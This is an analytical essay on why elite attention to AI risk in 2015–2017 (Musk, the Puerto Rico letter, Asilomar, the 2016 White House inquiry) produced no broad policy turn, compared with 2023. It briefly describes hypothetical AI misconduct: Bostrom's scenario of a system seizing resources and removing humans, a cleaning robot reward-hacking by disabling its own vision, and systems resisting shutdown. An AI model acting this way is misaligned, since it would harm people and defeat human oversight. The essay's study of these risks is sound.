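# Why elite attention to AI risk in 2015–2017 produced no broad policy turn, and what that says about 2023

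## Why 2015–2017 is compared with 2023

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. A handful of nonprofits and university institutes began working on it in the early 2000s, and for most of the next two decades they treated it mainly as a research problem. In 2023 many of them turned to governments, and some publicly called for a pause or halt in developing the most powerful systems. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had just come out, may have prompted this turn by convincing people in the field that dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Politicians also became more willing to listen in the same months, which could explain the turn just as well.

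Both changes appear in the strategy statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would now probably come before research, and that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One reason it gave was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, though it added that it had already expected smarter-than-human AI soon and the models only pushed some staff further toward that view. It also wrote that policymakers and the public had taken arguments about extinction more seriously than it expected, and that the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in public debate without being dismissed, had moved. Finally, it had become less hopeful that technical research would succeed in time. Because all these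 reasons favored the same decision, it is impossible to tell from 2023 alone which of them mattered.

Comparing 2023 with an earlier period may help separate the effect of elite attention from the effect of expecting powerful AI soon. Between 2014 and 2017, AI risk had elite attention, meaning interest from officials, business leaders and prominent scientists rather than the public. Elon Musk warned of it, the Obama White House held an inquiry on AI, and leading researchers signed the Asilomar principles. Most people in the field expected powerful AI later than they did in 2023, and organizations working on AI risk did not turn to policy on a large scale. If elite attention were enough to produce such a turn, it should have happened then.

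The lack of a broad policy turn in 2015–2017 fits the view that beliefs about timing drove the later turn, but it also fits other explanations. The organizations may have worried that rules made before anyone understood the technology or had reason to fear it would be useless or harmful. They may have had nothing specific to propose. Or officials may have been less willing to hear about the problem and act on it than the involvement of famous people suggested.

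### Timelines and *Superintelligence*

AI timelines are beliefs about how soon developers will build AI of a given power. They are most useful when stated as probabilities for specific dates. Two people who both say such AI is "decades away" may give very different odds that it arrives within ten years, and those odds matter most to someone deciding whether to act now.

The "given power" also needs a definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is a looser term from the funder Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his concrete tests was whether AI could do, unaided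 and at about the cost of human labor, the tasks that then made up most of the world's full-time jobs. A system that lacked many human abilities could also qualify, for instance by doing the work of scientists in a few crucial fields.

In 2016 Karnofsky, one of the field's main funders, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and presented this as a claim that needed defending. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1% or more. In the fall of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, and the median answer was nine years. The two figures suggest that people in the field had come to expect advanced AI sooner, but not by how much, because they come from different people, concern different kinds of AI and measure different things.

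Much of the elite attention in 2015–2017 goes back to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), Bostrom began a book in 2009 on threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The resulting book became a New York Times bestseller.

Bostrom argued that once machines match human intelligence they may go far beyond it, and he thought this was more likely to happen at a fast or medium pace than slowly. The first such system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else that would let it shape the future. Under what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent system can have almost any final goal, and a pointless one, such as calculating the digits of pi, is technically easier to build in than a concern for human welfare. Even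 a harmless goal could lead to harmful conduct because, under the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and remove threats to itself. Humans may be threats, and they are made of matter the system could use. Bostrom concluded that without a special effort to prevent it, the outcome could easily be human extinction.

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, called this reasoning highly speculative but plausible enough to prepare for. It listed ways the argument could fail. Developers might build powerful tools that do not pursue goals before they build agents that do. Progress past human ability might be slow, as in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of a strong human player to beating everyone. These doubts concern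 whether the danger is real, or how suddenly it would arrive. None of Bostrom's steps contains a date, and a reader could accept every one and still expect AGI in 2100. Elite attention could therefore grow without anybody's timelines getting shorter, and the comparison with 2023 depends on that.

### The organizations in 2014

Here, "safety organizations" means organizations whose stated aims include reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Few existed in 2014, and they had informally divided the work among themselves.

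MIRI was the oldest organization in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence meant better morals. He later rejected that assumption, and around 2003 the institute switched to what is now called alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals compatible with human interests. By 2014 it was doing mostly mathematical work. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) records 14 technical papers and reports, $1,237,557 in contributions, and growth from one full-time technical researcher to four by early 2015. By the time powerful people began paying attention to AI risk, MIRI had deliberately cut back its outreach and left politics to other groups, which it said were better placed to address the public, build coalitions and deal with policymakers.

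One of those others was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. It brought philosophers together with mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study large questions about humanity's future, on a budget of about $1 million a year. FHI counted more than 20 publications and policy reports for 2014. It also had access to government. Two of its researchers, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, contributed a chapter on existential risk from emerging technologies to that year's report by the British government's chief scientific adviser. But the chapter gave advice about new technologies in general, and FHI set up its AI governance program only in 2017, as Sandberg relates. The institute closed in April 2024.

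The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was new, having held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Volunteers ran it under the MIT professor Max Tegmark. It specialized in bringing people together, and in 2015 it held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico and started a grant program for research on safe AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, which dates from 2012, was similar to FHI.

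MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (July 2015) shows what these groups regarded as success at the time. The institute thanked its donors for helping the effort reach a tipping point. It was celebrating that AI researchers had started to take the problem seriously. This is field building, which means raising the number and standing of the people who work on a problem in the expectation that results will come later.

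Open Philanthropy joined them as a funder in 2015. It had begun as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In August 2015 it gave $1,186,000 to FLI's grant program, which Musk was funding with $10 million (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*). That was nearly as much as MIRI had raised in the previous year. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority, so from then on a donor with far more money than any of the research groups could decide which work in the field was funded. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and put its total giving since 2014, across all causes, at more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

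### Kingdon's policy windows

Elite attention does not turn into law by itself. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. He rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and politicians choose the best one. In his account three processes, or "streams," run separately:

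- In the problem stream, conditions compete for the notice of officials, who can attend seriously to only a few at a time.
- In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government circulate proposals and revise them, often for years, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable.
- In the political stream, elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups determine whether people in office have the motive and the opportunity to act.

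Kingdon drew on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organizations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes it as a model in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. A policy window is the short time in which someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who spend their own time and resources joining them policy entrepreneurs.

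*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) argues that most windows for policy change close before anyone has used them. Attention can jump to a new problem in a week, while a proposal for major change takes far longer to mature, so advocates need to have one finished before the attention comes. The paper adds that officials may keep attending to a problem only if they know a solution exists. The lack of proposals in 2015–2017 may therefore have helped keep the political opening shallow, in which case the two are not rival explanations.

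In American drug law, for example, public anger over a scandal helped pass a bill that a senator had begun for other reasons. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, and he later introduced a bill to address high prices and misleading advertising. Then news came from Europe that thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. By Kefauver's later account his bill was losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. He reintroduced the bill with provisions that the Food and Drug Administration had drafted to prevent a similar disaster. Both houses of Congress passed it unanimously on October 2, 1962, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized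 Drug Development* (2012) recounts, and manufacturers have since had to prove that a drug works before they can sell it.

Users of Kingdon's model share a vocabulary but not definitions. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports this criticism and tries to remedy the problem. For example, a researcher can easily look back at a year in which nothing passed and declare that the window was never open. The model also explains when governments act, while the puzzle here concerns advocates who mostly did not ask them to.

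The comparison is still useful because it casts doubt on the idea that long timelines explain why people stayed out of policy. If good proposals take years to mature, someone who expects AGI in 20 years has a reason to start drafting early. Long timelines would keep that person out of policy only if they also believed, for instance, that early work would be wasted or that research has to come first.

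### Three signs of a policy turn

In this report, a broad policy turn means a shift by many safety organizations toward changing what governments do. Such a shift should be visible in their budgets, staffing and public demands.

Money means the share of an organization's spending, or of a funder's grants, that goes to changing government action. Grants for technical research do not count. Research on the politics and governance of advanced AI, which people in the field called "AI strategy" around 2015–2017, is a borderline case and is best counted separately, as preparation. It may contribute to what Kingdon calls the policy stream, and a later campaign may depend on it, but the label did not mean lobbying, and a paper on how states might compete over AI contains no request to officials.

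"Staff" here means people whose job is to influence policy. The Future of Life Institute, for example, started with volunteers and now lists more than 20 full-time employees, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking.

A public demand is a request, made openly, that governments take a particular step, such as MIRI's call for an international agreement to halt AI progress. A statement that AI should benefit everyone doesn't count as a public demand, even if many famous people sign it.

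Demands take the fewest resources of the three, so they show most clearly what an organization wanted. An institute with four researchers can publish a letter even though it cannot open a Washington office. In 2017, FLI rallied 3,700 scientists from 100 countries behind the United Nations treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and it released a short film on autonomous weapons that was screened at a UN meeting in Geneva. At least one safety organization therefore knew how to campaign for government action during the earlier period, so a lack of comparable demands about AGI would be hard to explain by inexperience or small budgets alone.

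## Musk's warnings, the Puerto Rico letter and the Asilomar principles

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, became the most famous person to take up Bostrom's argument. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a talk that October he likened AI to "summoning the demon" and said it might be humanity's biggest threat, according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). He was comparing AI developers to people who summon demons they think they can control, as KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* explains. He also said in the talk that he was increasingly inclined to favor some regulatory oversight, but he didn't describe any.

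Musk therefore leaned toward government action early on. The safety organizations that he went on to fund took their case to AI researchers first.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as finding research directions that would increase AI's benefits while avoiding pitfalls. The organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. To encourage frank discussion, the organizers kept journalists out and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission.

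One session dealt with the economy and another with how and when anyone might build human-level AI. In a third, Musk and Bostrom spoke on whether there could be an "intelligence explosion," the rapid leap past human intelligence that Bostrom had described. Legislation came up on the last morning, mostly for machines that already existed or soon would. The program included the example that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 traffic deaths in the United States each year, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thank-you notes. The program lists speakers from universities and companies but none from a government.

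*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the resulting letter for FLI on January 11. The letter had more than 70 signatories at the time, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The count on FLI's page is now 11,251.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial," so that AI systems do what people want. It mentions ending disease and poverty as possible benefits, but it refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls." It never uses the words "extinction" or "superintelligence," and it proposes no rules. A longer accompanying document gave examples of useful research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published a version of that document under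 the letter's title, warning that its examples were not a complete list.

The letter's mild wording attracted signatories who disagreed about the danger, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who publicly dismissed the idea of machines taking over. The longer document covered loss of control over advanced AI among many other topics, and within months GiveWell was unsure how many signatories believed they were endorsing research on that one. The letter is good evidence that leading researchers no longer minded being publicly associated with people who worried about superintelligence, but weak evidence that they shared the worry.

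### Musk's $10 million and the founding of OpenAI

Four days after the letter came out, FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Musk gave the letter as his reason. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adding that he agreed with them. According to CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisors, most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

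FLI then invited researchers to apply and offered to fund new centers for the study of AI policy. GiveWell lists the questions FLI suggested to those centers, including whether a policy should apply worldwide, in one country or within one organization, and whether it should be a mandatory regulation or an industry guideline. These questions show that FLI had already thought about binding rules. It wanted applicants to judge policies by whether anyone could enforce them and verify compliance, and by whether they would reduce risk without stifling useful technology. In Kingdon's terms, FLI was paying for work in the policy stream, and it regarded regulation as something to study before anyone asked for it.

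On July 1, 2015, FLI announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the teams would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy over up to three years. Three projects developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions. The list also included a study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons, and a joint Oxford–Cambridge center for research on AI policy. FLI kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising.

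GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy contributed. The call for proposals was the first formal one in the field, and Open Philanthropy wanted the academics who applied to feel that it had been worth their time. It worried that rejecting good proposals would put talented people off the subject. It also thought it was too early to know which lines of research would matter once AI became dangerous, so it welcomed a variety of them. These are reasons for building a field, and they would apply whether a donor expected advanced AI in 15 years or in 50.

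Musk then helped build AI. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, and argued that the world needed a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. According to KQED, Musk also maintained that open-sourcing AI technology would prevent a single company from controlling it. Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter as a Google researcher, became OpenAI's research director.

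This plan needed no government's permission or help. It was still a response to risk, since its founders thought the character of the leading developers would affect how things turned out. But it also added a competitor to the field, and within two years Musk was telling politicians that AI companies needed regulators because they were competing with each other.

### How FLI made the Asilomar principles

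FLI held its second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast, shortly after the White House published its reports on AI. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for the researchers FLI was funding, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference. This time FLI wanted to find out whether people in AI shared a vision of how the technology should develop.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), FLI's staff began drafting the principles before the conference. They read reports on AI's opportunities and threats, listed the opinions they found on how to manage AI, and condensed the points of overlap into a set of principles. They then surveyed the people they had invited and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the list, added some principles and reworded others, and sometimes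 produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the attendees on each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

A 90% threshold favors wording that hardly anyone objects to. FLI had also invited everyone who voted, so a principle that met the threshold may not have had the same level of support among AI researchers generally.

The published principles then gathered outside signatures. An early count on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, and the current total is 5,720. A 2023 California resolution, reproduced in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), divides the same total into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, so fewer than a third of the signatories worked in the field. The researchers included many of the field's leaders, among them Demis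 Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. The other signatories included Musk, Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

Of the 23 principles, five concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and the last five concern what FLI called longer-term issues. Five of the 23 bear most directly on catastrophic risk and how to respond to it.

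The principle on the link between science and policy calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. It leaves open what they should discuss, so a researcher who told a senator that AI needed no regulation would be following it.

Under the Asilomar principle "Race Avoidance," teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety standards. This is the clearest request to companies in the list. But no common safety standards for advanced AI existed in 2017, and the principle includes no way to check whether a team is cooperating.

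The "Capability Caution" principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts do not agree on any. It is the closest the list comes to discussing timelines, and it gives no dates. Two signatories interpreted it differently in comments published by the Future of Life Institute. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because he opposed all unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might come very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as advice to plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

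The principle on risks seems the strongest of all, but what it requires depends on a probability it doesn't give. Under it, catastrophic or existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact." Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so even a small chance of human extinction would justify an enormous effort. But someone who puts the chance at practically zero can sign the principle and conclude that nothing needs doing.

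The last of the five, on recursive self-improvement, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Developers of such systems would presumably have to adopt these measures, but the text doesn't specify what they are or who should impose them. The heads of the leading laboratories had signed a document that included Bostrom's main fear, but they had not agreed on who should do what about it.

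### Musk before the governors

On July 15, 2017, six months after Asilomar, Musk spoke to more than 30 state governors at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island. He talked mostly about cars, energy and space. When the host, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk turned to AI and called for regulation. The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* has a transcript.

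Musk said that governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and that companies then resist for years. He thought this had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, whose failures hurt some people without endangering society as a whole. But he believed AI put civilization itself at risk, so he wanted governments to be "proactive" because by the time they reacted it would be too late.

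He also argued that companies could not restrain themselves, because one that holds back while its competitors build AI will lose to them, and its shareholders will ask why it is so slow. A regulator can tell all the companies at once to pause until it is satisfied that they can go on safely. This argument directly challenges the race avoidance principle, which Musk had signed. If he was right, cooperation between developers would break down when it mattered.

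Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, asked Musk how leaders should deal with such a large subject, and Musk advised them to learn as much as possible about AI's progress first. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would want regulation "before we know exactly what we're dealing with," and still didn't understand what the rules would be, beyond slowing down. Musk replied that the government should set up a regulatory agency that would first learn what AI developers were doing and, once it understood the situation, make rules to protect the public. GeekWire understood him to mean a federal agency.

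Musk repeated this on a call with Tesla's investors in August, when he distinguished "insight" from "oversight" and denied that he wanted to stop AI development. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that Musk had not said how he would get the government to act.

The demand was bolder than anything in the Puerto Rico letter or the Asilomar principles, but Musk offered no draft law and did not define which AI systems the agency would cover or what should make it order a pause. He made his case to governors, who cannot create a federal agency. He was much more specific about a change in state law that Tesla wanted, which would let manufacturers sell cars directly to consumers. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that this came up when he met privately with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut.

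### The replies

Governor Hickenlooper told NPR that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else from the meeting (Connecticut Public, *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). He suggested that a bipartisan group of governors work through possible solutions, but there were no proposals to give him.

The technology industry was less receptive. During a live video about a week after the speech, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about Musk's call for regulation. Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and considered it "pretty irresponsible." According to TechCentral, he also thought people shouldn't call for AI to slow down. Musk wrote on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited." Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View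 of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, reported that many AI experts agreed with Zuckerberg. The article quoted the machine-learning professor Pedro Domingos, who complained that researchers had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers without making "a dent."

Several researchers who rejected Musk's argument had signed the Puerto Rico letter. LeCun told NPR that the desire to dominate others has to do with testosterone rather than intelligence, and that AI systems won't have testosterone. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dismissed Musk's "obsession" as a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that AI needed regulation like the Pacific Ocean needed global warming. He and LeCun supported safety research but not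 new rules, and two and a half years earlier they had been among the leading researchers whose agreement Musk cited when he gave FLI $10 million.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who had signed both the letter and the principles, thought machines as smart as humans needed no immediate attention. Most of the 300 leading AI researchers he had surveyed thought such machines were at least 50 years away, and he trusted safety researchers to have worked out the safeguards by then. He still wanted governments to start regulating the "stupid AI" of 2017 at once, because of its biased algorithms, threats to privacy and potential use in autonomous weapons.

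Martin Ford, who wrote a book on robots and jobs, thought Musk's fears were legitimate but probably 30 to 50 years from coming true. His main objection to regulating AI immediately was that the United States could not afford to fall behind China. That objection would still apply, and might be stronger, if AGI were only five years away. Long timelines were a common reason for rejecting Musk's demand, but people outside the safety organizations usually had other reasons too.

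It is hard to establish whether any safety organization backed the demand. The reports in Fortune, Discover and NPR quote executives, professors and politicians, but none quotes MIRI, FHI or FLI for or against it. This is only weak evidence that none did, because reporters choose whom to call and an endorsement could easily have gone unnoticed. There were reasons to hesitate. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had listed counterproductive regulation among the risks of its grant to FLI, although it expected the grant to make such regulation less likely.

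### California's endorsement

FLI's own dealings with a legislature a year later are more informative. In April 2018, California Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles. He told Techwire that he expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area" (*Kiley*). The Assembly passed the resolution on June 25 and the Senate on August 30 (Plural Policy, *ACR 215*, 2018), with no votes against it in either house.

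The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. Its only instruction is that the Assembly's chief clerk send copies to Kiley. The resolution changed no law, created no agency, spent no money and placed no duty on any company.

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles do not establish enforceable policies, but calls the vote historic. Jessica Cussins, FLI's AI policy lead, said that new norms were needed to counteract "dangerous race dynamics" and encouraged other governments to support the principles too. Musk had told governors that a regulator was needed to address those same dynamics, but FLI asked a friendly legislature to endorse shared values instead.

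Unanimous votes for a text like this reveal little about how much lawmakers cared. Kiley presented his resolution partly as a way to strengthen California's competitive edge in AI. Another Assembly member introduced a virtually identical resolution in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) notes that the principles are not legally binding and that the resolution did not specifically address extinction risk. No organization registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted the resolution 74 to 0, but it died in the Senate.

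### Who should act, and who could make them

The table below sorts the main requests of these years by who was supposed to act and whether anyone could have forced them to.

| Request | Addressee | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico letter, January 2015: expand research on robust and beneficial AI | Researchers | None |
| FLI grants, July 2015: carry out the funded projects and report on them every year | The 37 teams | Grant conditions |
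| Asilomar, January 2017: cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | Companies and other developers | None |
| Asilomar: hold a constructive exchange on AI | Researchers and policymakers | None |
| Asilomar: plan for catastrophic risks and control self-improving AI | Unspecified | None |
| Musk, July 2017: set up an agency to study AI and then regulate it | Government | Law, if legislators passed one |
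| FLI, August 2018: support the Asilomar principles | Governments | None |

OpenAI is not listed because its founders asked nothing of anyone else. Musk's speech is the only entry that would have led to binding rules on AI developers, and he funded and advised safety organizations but did not lead one. FLI campaigned on autonomous weapons, so it had no general objection to asking governments for laws.

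The elite attention of these years led the safety organizations to make very few public demands. Their appeals to researchers drew thousands of signatures and hundreds of grant applications, but the organizations had chosen the audience and subject of those appeals themselves. In 2016 the White House asked for the public's views on AI, which gave them a chance to tell officials directly what they wanted from government.

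## The 2016 White House inquiry and what safety organizations told it

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced an inquiry into AI in May 2016. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the inquiry's main report, lists five public workshops between May 24 and July 7. They covered law and governance, AI for social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and effects on society and the economy. More than 2,000 people attended.

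The workshop on safety and control took place on June 28 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Several speakers cited a recent paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," and its first author, Dario Amodei, also spoke. The paper describes what could go wrong with a cleaning robot. It might switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet if they let it experiment freely. Participants also wanted AI developers to learn from the engineers who make aircraft, bridges and power plants safe. Officials therefore heard about some of the problems that safety organizations worked on, presented as ordinary engineering.

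### An open invitation

On June 27, OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked the public for comments "for the purpose of recommending directions for research and determining challenges and opportunities." It listed 11 topics, including legal and governance implications, safety and control, and gaps in research. Comments were due July 22, and OSTP would not consider responses over 2,000 words.

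Felten and Lyons, the two OSTP officials running the inquiry, released the 161 responses on September 6, 2016 (Felten and Lyons 2016). OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains all of them. Respondents included companies, professional societies, think tanks, a truck driver who expected to lose his job, and a person whose only advice was to use "Clarke's three laws," presumably meaning Asimov's laws of robotics.

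Organizations could respond to the inquiry without a lobbyist, a Washington office or government contacts. MIRI, FHI and FLI all did, so their responses are unusually direct evidence of what they wanted from the US government in 2016.

### What MIRI, FHI and FLI asked for

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote its main submission. MIRI's concern was that an advanced system would pursue its programmed goals too well, rather than rebel against them, and that those goals might differ from what its designers intended. Most of the submission describes research that could help. Some of it would find ways to specify goals that capture what people want, and some would make systems pursue those goals reliably. A third kind would limit the damage from design errors, for example by letting people shut a system down without giving it a reason to resist the shutdown or cause it.

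Soares recommended that, in the long term, governments use incentives to get AI developers to cooperate, because developers who fear losing a race will neglect safety. For the present, he wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space." His reasons were that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could soon save lives and solve social problems.

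Neither reason was that AGI was far away, since Soares wrote that researchers did not know when the breakthroughs would come. He used this uncertainty to argue for starting technical work immediately, and he called such research the best available tool for learning "what needs to be done." This suggests that MIRI was not waiting for a better moment to propose a regulation it already had in mind.

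FHI was more emphatic. Bostrom submitted its response jointly with the Oxford–Cambridge center for AI policy that FLI had helped fund the year before. In the version OSTP published, he wrote that regulating AI because of long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable." He gave timing as a reason, saying that existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society on that scale and might not be for decades.

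FHI asked the government to talk to research groups like itself and to fund technical safety research. It named four topics that were ready for funding:

- Scalable oversight: getting a system to behave as intended when people can check its work only occasionally.
- Interruptibility: removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from satisfying the letter of its objective in a destructive way.
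- Value learning: working out what people want from their behavior, even when they act irrationally.

In the same response, Bostrom's institute said it had informally advised the British prime minister's office, a US intelligence research agency, and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore in the previous year. It could have suggested a policy to any of them, and its private advice may have differed from what it told the White House. But its public advice to the American government was to fund research and leave AI unregulated.

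FLI responded twice, the second time with a revised text by Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders. FLI warned that if AI came to exceed most human abilities, safety would become a question "of existential importance." It wanted at least 5% of AI funding spent on making systems safe, robust, understandable and aligned with human values. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the federal government expected to spend about $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016. Five percent would have been about $60 million, far more than FLI's own grant program was distributing.

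FLI also wanted policies to encourage developers of transformative AI to work together, but did not say which ones. It neither requested nor opposed regulation of advanced AI. The revised response's section on legal and governance implications discusses only whether robots should have legal rights, a debate FLI considered premature. FLI was much more definite about autonomous weapons. It wanted the United States to support international agreements that would keep humans in control of them.

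An organization might publicly ask for less than it wants so that officials will take it seriously. This could explain why FLI didn't mention regulation. It explains MIRI and FHI less well, because they could also have left the subject out but instead advised against regulation.

### What others asked for

Some of the organizations that dismissed superintelligence wanted more law than MIRI or FHI did. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, told OSTP that most AI researchers were skeptical of Bostrom's ideas and that false fears should not hold back research. But it also wanted lawyers, researchers and companies to draft model laws on who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. It thought legislatures should pass "reasonable statutes", one field at a time, instead of leaving the matter to individual court cases. It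 also suggested that the government consider limiting how fast and how widely AI makes decisions in some settings, so that people can keep control.

AAAI was thinking about systems that already traded shares or would soon drive cars, and it could say which decisions might go wrong and whom the law should hold responsible. MIRI, by contrast, was worried about systems whose design nobody yet knew.

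The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. It saw a need for standards on testing and monitoring AI, and asked officials to consult researchers before making decisions.

Business groups mostly opposed new rules. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that existing laws already covered AI well and that people who feared rogue AI assumed machines could become conscious. Soares had explicitly rejected that assumption in his submission. The Chamber did support government research into safety and bias.

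The Niskanen Center (2016), a Washington think tank, urged officials to avoid "hyperbolic hypothetical doomsday scenarios" and to intervene only once the prospect of harm was realistic. To support its case against regulation, it quoted a safety organization, FLI, which had written that the best way to manage AI was to accelerate safety research rather than impede the technology.

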